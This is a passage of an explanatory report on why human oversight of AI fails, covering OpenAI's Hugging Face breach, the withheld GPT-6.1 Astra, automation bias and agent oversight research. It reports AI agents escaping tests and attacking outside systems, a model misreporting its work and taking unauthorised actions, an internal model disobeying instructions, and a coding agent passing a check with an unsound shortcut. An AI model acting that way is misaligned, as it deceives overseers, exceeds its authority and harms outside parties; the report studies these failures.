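This case connects urgency to a missing safeguard more directly than the other OpenAI cases, because the executives themselves gave the schedule as their reason. It does not show that their answer caused the breach. Showing that would require evidence that the monitoring the employees wanted would have led someone to stop the tests in time, and what happened in the following weeks leaves this in doubt.

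OpenAI staff received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, teams saw AI agents acting against their intended goals and failed to raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents under test. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios does not say whether they were thinking about a deadline. More monitoring might only have produced more alerts for people to dismiss, or it might have shown the danger more clearly or come with a rule about when to halt a test.

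The link to the release schedule is also uncertain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the incident. Some of the other models tested may have had release dates, but this one may not have had a launch deadline.

Other causes are possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have very bad security and careless training practices, and that its competitors were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. An email exchange at OpenAI cannot explain the incidents at the other three companies, although all four are racing one another.

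According to a later Indian Express report, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, employees had repeatedly warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with rivals. Many of these warnings concerned who could see the company's secrets rather than how it tested its models, but they make it less likely that the executives' reply in 2026 was an isolated lapse. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security, and one person told reporters that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

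### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. During his three and a half years at the company, he helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his central complaint that OpenAI fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

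Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. This moves part of the checking to after the release. He argued that the approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that they do more harm as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's error could not lead to disaster.

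Robinson also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the speed of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, urgency removes both individual checks and the time people would need to fix the process.

He described a lack of safety expertise as well as a problem with speed. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Uber showed a similar lack of expertise when it chose a safety manager with no background in safety. Extra weeks of testing would help less if nobody knew how to design the layers of protection he described.

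Current and former OpenAI employees disagreed about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He accepted that companies should learn from real use what they cannot learn any other way, but objected to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. An employee who writes as "roon" replied that the practice had been a great success, and that if scaling further now proved too dangerous, the company would have learned this through iterative deployment. Another employee, Joshua Achiam, agreed with Robinson that AI companies had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, and thought that practices adequate for the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

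The argument depends on whether a mistake can still be corrected after release. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, although it had already reached users. But OpenAI could not undo the intrusion at Hugging Face by restoring an older model.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It said it would also "pause training or hold back models" when it needed to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). It had a recent example of this.

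### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In internal tests, the model misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor did, and it took actions that users had not authorised, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

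OpenAI had strong reasons to release the model. Its annual developer conference was about to begin, and its rival Anthropic launched a new model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The model was also less prone than before to giving up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI could have used to justify a release. The safety check still stopped the release, which counts against any claim that deadlines always override checks.

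The decision also matches the promise of May 2025. OpenAI then used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but in September 2026 poor results on deception helped to stop a launch. The doubts in 2025 came from people's impressions even though the numbers looked good, whereas in 2026 the problem appeared in the test results. The Astra decision therefore does not show whether OpenAI would now stop a release because its testers felt uneasy about a model that had passed every test.

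OpenAI was under exceptional scrutiny that month. A Senate hearing on rogue AI was due within days, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported a slower pace of development. Releasing a model with known deception problems would have been unusually damaging then. The company also had another model ready, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the next day, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

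OpenAI had held back models before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August because it was concerned that hackers could use the model to overwhelm defenders. By then, Anthropic had stopped testing its own models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches, according to the same report. OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks a month before the Astra delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that the order of events does not prove a connection and that the company had not said who decided on the delay. OpenAI was still able to stop a release after breaking up the team most associated with such decisions.

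Checks before release do not cover models that staff already use inside the company. OpenAI withdrew an internal model after it disobeyed instructions, then improved the safeguards and put it back into use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes this as voluntary oversight, because no law required the company to act. California's law on advanced AI, the only such state law in force when the article appeared, requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use but sets no minimum standard. OpenAI disclosed the misbehaviour at least ten weeks after it happened, and until then outsiders could not judge whether the check had worked.

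### Missed reviews at xAI, in courts and at Amazon

Checks also fail when nobody has decided to trade safety for speed. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said publicly that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, bypassing the company's code review. It promised new measures to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

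The statement about the skipped review at xAI described a check that one person could get around, and did not mention a deadline as the cause. If software accepts changes without review, a rule requiring review has little force, and both hurried and malicious employees can skip the check.

Two American federal judges reported a similar lapse in review in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked about serious errors in their rulings. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both said that the faulty rulings had gone out before the usual review in their chambers, and both withdrew them after the errors came to light.

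Both judges had the expertise to catch the errors and a procedure for doing so. More legal training would not have helped, because the drafts skipped the stage where that knowledge would have been used. In their letters, however, the judges described mistakes in handling drafts and did not say that anyone had cut the review to save time. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, so someone other than the person using the AI tool checks it before it enters the public record.

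Amazon's case is more disputed. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools were involved in two outages at the company's cloud business, one of them in December 2025. According to the newspaper, the engineers had been able to make their changes without the second person's approval that Amazon normally required. In March it reported that Amazon had called engineers together after a series of outages on its shopping site, and that an internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors.

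Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the December outage to user error, saying that an engineer had broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It also said that only one of the incidents on the shopping site had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI.

The company's explanation of the December outage is compatible with a failure of oversight. If one engineer's access was enough to put a change into effect, the change lacked a second approval, whether a person or an AI tool had proposed it. The public accounts do not show that a deadline was the reason. But AI coding tools can also create time pressure, because engineers can use them to propose more changes in a day while the number of senior colleagues available to review them stays the same.

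## The view that organisations expect perfection too soon

An organisation has to decide how many reviewers to employ, how to treat mistakes and how long to fund a programme before it knows how often its AI will be wrong. Another explanation for failed oversight is that leaders make these decisions expecting almost no errors from the first day. This problem is separate from urgency, because a company that gives every check enough time can still fail if nobody is responsible for dealing with the errors found, or if leaders close the programme when errors appear.

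Some managers explain their own failures this way. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) reported a survey of 782 people who run corporate IT infrastructure, 57% of whom had seen at least one AI project fail. Many in that group, though Gartner does not give the number, said they had expected too much, too fast. They had assumed AI would immediately automate complex tasks, cut costs or fix long-standing problems. Managers also blamed skill gaps and poor data.

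"Too much, too fast" can refer to three expectations among leaders, each harmful in a different way: that the AI will make hardly any errors, that reviewers will catch every error, or that the programme will pay for itself within months.

### Expecting the AI to be right

A leader who expects few errors will hire few people to handle them. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, and each error that reviewers find takes two hours to trace and correct. If leaders expect reviewers to find errors in 0.2% of outputs, they plan for 20 errors and 40 hours of work, about a quarter of one person's time. If reviewers instead find errors in 2%, correcting all 200 takes 400 hours, or two and a half people's time. With staff for only 40 hours, the company can correct one error in ten, and each new error that reviewers report adds to a backlog that nobody will clear.

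An organisation that expects AI to be perfect also has no plan for errors. Someone needs the authority to switch the system off, someone has to tell the people affected, and staff need a way to do the work without the AI while it is off. These arrangements cost money and look wasteful to anyone who thinks they will never be used.

The EDPS gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example of a weak system checked by unprepared reviewers. The system recommended cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe or incorrect, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing if they believe that human checks will make up for a system's defects.

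Leaders may also expect the AI to recognise a difficult case and hand it to a person. A system for deciding welfare claims, for example, could pass on any claim in which the income records conflict. It will do this only if its designers have built it to detect the conflict and refer the claim. Otherwise, it can decide the claim even when its answer is highly uncertain.

Forecasts about staffing suggest that such optimism is common. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 32% of respondents last year expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share now report that it did. Even so, 39% expect a reduction in the coming year. McKinsey does not separate reviewers from other employees, so the survey shows overestimation in general but not how thinly companies staff their oversight. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston,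 2026) discusses another industry survey, in which the organisations with better results had kept people involved in the work instead of attempting full autonomy at once. Those organisations also had stronger governance and measured their results more consistently, either of which could explain the difference.

### Expecting reviewers to catch everything

If reviewers are supposed to catch every error, any error that gets through looks like their fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

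Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They therefore believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

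The rules for approving a system can make the human responsible for failures before any accident happens. Elish explains that, under aviation certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover then goes badly, as on Air France Flight 447, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. An office rule that treats a reviewer's signature as proof of a careful check similarly makes the reviewer answerable for every error in the document, including those that nobody could have found in the time available.

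The Uber crash in Tempe supports Elish's idea but also shows its limits. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame because she was inattentive, but the criminal case placed all of it on her, even though Uber's own decisions had contributed to the crash.

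Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that investigators had already found the software fault by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. She also notes that the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. Her argument rests on a few well-documented accidents and press coverage. It explains how blame can shift to an operator but does not establish how often this happens.

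Blame also affects what an organisation learns, because people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. In a 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found that nursing units with better-regarded nurse managers had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. A similar effect could make an oversight programme appear to improve when it has not. Suppose reviewers miss 92 errors a month, and colleagues who notice them later report 69. The company then dismisses a reviewer over one of the missed errors, and colleagues start reporting only 23. Recorded misses have fallen by two-thirds even though reviewers still miss 92 errors a month.

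Reviewers may also change their decisions to protect themselves. The EDPS notes that operators sometimes hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Reviewers will tend to accept doubtful outputs if managers punish only mistaken overrides, and to reject too many outputs if managers punish only missed errors. No reviewer can avoid both kinds of mistake, so an organisation that tolerates neither will probably get whichever kind is harder to trace.

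### Expecting quick returns

An organisation that expects savings within months may turn that expectation into a target for reviewers. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, automatically compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records to find overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

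The more common argument is that impatient leaders abandon a programme before people have learned the work. Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a fall in productivity after an organisation adopts a new technology, followed by a rise above the starting point. Productivity falls at first because the organisation has to redesign its processes, retrain people and keep spare capacity in case the technology fails, while most of the benefit comes later.

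McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They used a mandatory survey, developed with the US Census Bureau, that asked plants about their use of AI in 2021, and a panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), reports that the survey covered about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% used any AI.

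The researchers scored plants on how intensively they used AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive, after allowing for differences in size, equipment, management and other technology. This comparison may mislead if the plants that chose AI differed in ways the survey missed, so the researchers made a second estimate using plants whose adoption of AI depended on whether they already had staff with AI skills. For these plants, the same difference in AI use lowered productivity by about 44%. They made up about 3% of the sample and had less digital data than most, so the 44% loss applies to businesses poorly prepared for AI, not to plants in general.

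Firms that were using AI by 2017 and still operating in 2021 went on to grow faster than other firms. A one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity at younger plants. Among firms of all ages, greater use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while the sector as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. These figures leave out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look more dependable than it was. The researchers also could not tell when the gains overtook the losses. The AI they studied was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar tools from before ChatGPT, and newer systems may take more or less time to produce gains.

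In the study, plants at least 25 years old suffered much larger losses, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of these to the plants dropping management practices that had worked. Fewer frontline workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Such practices help an organisation notice when something is going wrong, so these findings are the study's most relevant to oversight. Patience is only part of the remedy, because waiting longer would not have brought the practices back.

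The J-curve is also little help to managers deciding whether to wait. Suppose one project loses $100,000 a month for six months and then gains $60,000 a month, breaking even after 16 months. Another loses $100,000 a month for as long as it runs. After six months, each has lost $600,000, and a manager cannot tell them apart from the accounts. Closing both would stop the bad project but also give up the good one. The manager needs some other sign of learning, such as a rising catch rate or a fall in the time staff spend correcting each error.

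### The AI stethoscope that doctors stopped using

A British trial shows how hard it can be to tell why people stop using an AI tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope records a patient's heart for 15 seconds, and three algorithms then check the recording for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. Under the trial's protocol, doctors and nurses could decide when to use it.

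After 12 months, the 96 practices with the device had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the 109 without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial gave no good evidence of an overall gain. But patients examined with the device were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of similar patients in the other practices, with atrial fibrillation at 3.45 times the rate, and with valve disease at 1.92 times the rate.

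In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why the second set of figures is weaker. The researchers randomised which practices received the device, but not which patients a doctor examined with it. The comparison therefore depends on how well they matched the two groups of patients, and it covers only about half of those examined, because they could not link the records of the rest. News reports in August 2025 had described the trial as a success on the basis of this comparison.

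A rough calculation also suggests that the figure of 2.33 overstates the real effect on examined patients. Practices recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, so they examined at most 1.8% of them. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the practices' total by about 2.4%, which the trial could easily have missed. But doctors mostly listen to the hearts of people they are worried about. If those people had five times the average risk, the total would have risen by about 12%, well above the 2% at the top of the trial's range.

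The 972 people who used the device averaged 13 examinations each, about one a month. After 12 months, 70% of the surgeries had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker told the publication that the device added extra steps to routine care and did not work well with the practices' electronic records.

The clinicians' own account suggests that use faded because the device fitted poorly into a short appointment. Practices may have given up before the examination became routine, but impatience is an unlikely explanation because no manager closed the programme for missing a target. Instead, individual clinicians stopped using the device. A lack of training is also unlikely to explain the decline, because the practices had received training.

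The tool may also have been too little help to justify the effort. A blood test or scan showed that two-thirds of the patients it flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. A screening tool can be useful even with two false alarms for each real case, but a doctor who had expected it to be nearly always right would have been disappointed. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a review, describes better results elsewhere, in a randomised trial in Nigeria where an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of a heart condition linked to pregnancy, compared with routine care. Poor fit is the best-supported explanation for the British decline, though clinicians might have tolerated the extra steps for a more useful device. A trial that sent the results straight into patients' records would help to separate the two explanations.

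### How many AI projects companies abandon

The most widely quoted evidence of impatience is a survey by the financial data company S&P Global (2025) of 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. Of these, 42% said their company had abandoned most of its AI projects before they reached production, up from 17% a year earlier. On average, organisations scrapped 46% of projects between the first trial and broad adoption. S&P Global collected the 42% figure in late 2024 and the 17% figure in late 2023, so neither describes the AI systems of 2026.

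Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so the rise is too large to be sampling error. S&P Global links it to companies trying to deliver generative AI projects quickly. But respondents estimated their employers' records from memory, and the question was about projects that had never entered regular use. Companies run trials partly to find out which ideas to drop. The survey therefore gives little evidence that leaders close working oversight programmes before reviewers have learned the job.

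Gartner's survey of IT managers produced a lower figure because it measured something different. It found that 20% of AI uses failed outright, 28% fully succeeded and met their financial targets, and the rest fell somewhere between. A separate Gartner survey published in 2025 found that 45% of organisations with the most developed AI practices kept their projects running for at least three years. Stopping a project early can also be good management. In September 2026 Gartner reported that companies that regularly reviewed their AI projects, and dropped or cut back the weak ones, had positive returns on 81% of their projects. TechInformed points out that Gartner did not define a positive return or show that these habits caused it.

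Other published figures are too weak to use. Digitalisation World's *43% of enterprise AI initiatives may fail as leaders face shrinking timelines* reports a survey of 467 executives by HCLTech, which sells AI services. The 43% is a prediction, not a count of failed projects. Fair Play Talks reports that the employment company G-P surveyed 2,850 business leaders and found that nearly 70% were prepared to cut AI spending if they missed their goals this year. This figure measures intent, and many of those leaders may never act on it.

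Official data show no general retreat from AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that use grew over the period. Between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. Companies could still be dropping many projects while starting others, which a count of AI users would not reveal.

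### Whether early errors are acceptable

Even if early errors are unavoidable, tolerating them while people learn may harm others. A retailer whose system recommends the wrong shoes can apologise and improve it. But a patient who receives the wrong chemotherapy isn't helped when the hospital's system gives better advice a year later, and no correction can help a person killed by a mistaken military strike. The laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the fact that a system is still learning would be a poor excuse for failing to do so.

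In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It accepts lighter arrangements for lower risks. On this view, hospital leaders would be right to demand very few harmful errors from the start, but mistaken to assume they could achieve this without extra staff, testing and time.

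Refusing to accept any early errors also does harm, because people make mistakes without AI. If doctors miss 10% of cases of a disease but would miss only 6% with the help of an AI system, then for every hundred patients with the disease, a hospital that waits for a perfect system misses four it could have diagnosed. The argument for waiting is strongest where the AI might cause new kinds of harm or irreversible harm, or where the people at risk have not agreed to take part.

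Staged release is meant to let an organisation learn from an AI's errors while limiting who can be harmed by them. In the first stage, the AI runs alongside the existing process, and staff compare its outputs with people's decisions but don't act on the outputs. The organisation then uses the AI on a small number of real cases, with a person checking each one, and expands its use only if errors stay below a limit set beforehand. Setting the limit early makes it harder for managers to excuse bad results or to cancel a sound project after a single mistake.

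Choosing a limit involves a trade-off. Suppose a hospital would accept a serious error in 0.2% of cases but not in 1%, and it tests a system on 500 cases.

| Rule for stopping | Chance of stopping an acceptable system (0.2%) | Chance of stopping an unacceptable system (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| At the first serious error | 63% | 99% |
| At the third serious error | 8% | 88% |

A leader who expects perfection is in effect applying the rule in the first row, which rejects most acceptable systems. The rule in the second row keeps nearly all of them but also lets about one in eight unacceptable systems reach the next stage. The second rule is probably better for a tool that sorts appointment requests, but a hospital might reasonably choose the first for a tool that sets radiation doses and accept that it will often have to stop, investigate and start again.

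An error limit protects only against errors that somebody counts. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group of users first, but the trial could not reveal the fault because it included no test for sycophancy. Confirming that a system stays below a very low limit also takes many cases. A run of 3,000 cases without a serious error shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. Hospitals can sometimes collect thousands of similar scans, but armed forces rarely have comparable numbers of similar strikes with reliable records of who was hit, and an enemy may change its behaviour between stages. Exercises and silent trials can reveal some of a weapon's faults, but they cannot show that its error rate in combat will stay below such a low limit.

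## The view that human review cannot do what is asked of it

Some researchers doubt that people can oversee AI effectively even with good training, enough time and realistic expectations. They regard poor training, haste and unrealistic expectations as symptoms of a deeper mistake, which is giving people a task they cannot do.

An agency that buys an AI system to save labour has a lasting reason to prefer short checks, even without a deadline. If an official takes 20 minutes to decide a benefits claim and the system takes seconds, a thorough 15-minute check of its decision saves a quarter of the official's time, whereas a three-minute check saves 85%. The agency also has little reason to train reviewers well if it employs them mainly to satisfy a rule that a person must be involved. Leaders who believe that a person will catch every mistake can easily come to expect perfection.

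Good conditions may not be enough to make human review work. Uber's operator in Tempe was trained and had no backlog of cases to rush through, but she looked away from the road.

### Green's study of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, set out a detailed version of this argument for public bodies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight. He used the term only for a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies to reviewing single outputs, not to monitoring a system or approving it before use.

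Twenty of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by having someone sign off on each decision without thinking about it. Many of these policies also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the decision may already have harmed them, and many people will not know they can ask.

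Another 14 policies rely on the discretion of the person who makes the final decision. Green argues that people use this discretion badly, accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some of those overrides may have been sound. A judge can consider facts that the tool leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but this uncertainty does not readily explain the racial difference.

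The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes work can already override algorithms, but often do so badly. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors.

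### Checking a system that is better than the checker

Green's explanation is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict more accurately than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which he considers harder than predicting unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a medical trial that fits this account. Access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, barely helped doctors with diagnostic reasoning. Those who had it scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

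A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its results. Suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26% of cases, made up of 8% where the AI is wrong and 18% where the person is wrong. If the person's answer always prevails, accuracy falls to 80%. If a slower investigation settles every disagreement correctly, accuracy rises to 98%, because errors remain only in the 2% of cases where both are wrong.

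Review can still be useful when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI, provided the reviewer judges independently and the organisation has a good way to settle disagreements. Both conditions are hard to meet, because reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own, and investigating a quarter of all cases would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

### How a human check can make a bad system acceptable

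Green's second objection is that human oversight policies legitimise systems that agencies should not use at all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and if it can, there is still the danger of error and bias that worried the court.

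A case in Detroit shows how human review can also shift blame from the technology to the people using it. Police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's suppliers blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. According to Green, the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even a careful detective would struggle to make such a tool safe. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. A detective who rejected 90% of those and accepted all four right ones would still accept about ten wrong matches, so roughly seven in ten of the accepted matches would be wrong.

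Elish described how operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Green adds that an oversight policy can set this up in advance by naming a frontline employee as the safeguard, so that the employee is blamed instead of the leaders who chose the system. He also argues that reliable review would make it harder to oppose tools that critics consider unjust even when accurate, such as those that expand surveillance. His cases show agencies and courts using human review to defend systems, but not how many of those systems agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised a human check.

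### Why people stop watching a reliable system

Reviewers of a more reliable system get less of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed. They also have less reason to pay attention, because a careless check almost always has the same result as a careful one. Those who start to skim will see no ill effects for a long time.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners were susceptible, and simple practice did not overcome the complacency. Training and explicit instructions to verify the system also did not prevent automation bias.

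Training could still be useful even if that conclusion is correct. Green, who relies on the review, says training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Training that raised the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 70% could be well worth paying for, even though some bias would remain. The finding about competing tasks also suggests giving reviewers nothing else to do while they check, though they may find their own distractions, as the operator in Tempe did.

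Improvements in an AI system can also outweigh a large decline in reviewers' attention. If the system's error rate halves from 2% to 1%, and reviewers used to catch 60% of the errors, more errors will reach the public only if the catch rate falls below 20%. The greater danger is that an organisation goes on assuming a 60% catch rate when it decides which systems are safe enough to use.

### Whether using AI erodes skill

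Reviewers may also forget how to do the work themselves. Doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel can now use software that marks suspicious spots. They still have to notice growths that the software misses, so losing the skill to find them unaided would make the doctors less able to correct it.

Sánchez reports a Polish study of examinations that doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after they had been using it routinely. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign, not proof, because other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the drop.

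A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds of a find after removal, relative to before (95% confidence interval) |
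|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both Norwegian ranges. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss of that size, although the two studies measured different things. A doctor who had become worse at seeing polyps smaller than 5 mm would not stand out in the Norwegian figures. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

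Researchers have not yet settled whether AI erodes skill in this work. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 examinations before the trial began, so the trial cannot show whether Bainbridge was right to worry about people who never learn to do the job by hand.

### AI agents that take many steps

Review becomes harder when an AI system does more than give an answer. An AI agent takes a goal from a user, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 40% of runs will contain at least one mistake.

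For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

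A catch rate based on final outputs would miss this failure because the output was acceptable, even though the method was unsound and could have given a wrong answer with a different fly. But checking the method takes much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute.

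They argue that effective oversight of agents has four components:

- **Knowledge:** users understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret its steps as well as its result.
- **Control:** they can restrict its tools, its access to data and the actions it may take.
- **Intervention:** they can stop it, redirect it or undo its work in time.

Developers of the observed systems concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and gave less attention to the other two, even though the ability to pause a system is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to pause it.

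Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, provide clear controls, and show only the information each user needs. They want deployers to get access to records and independent assessments before adopting an agent, and to give overseers the time, training and authority to stop it. They also want teams and organisations to have their own checks, so that oversight does not depend on one user. Their fieldwork shows how an agent's failures can stay hidden, but not how often this happens. They do not conclude that organisations should abandon human oversight of agents.

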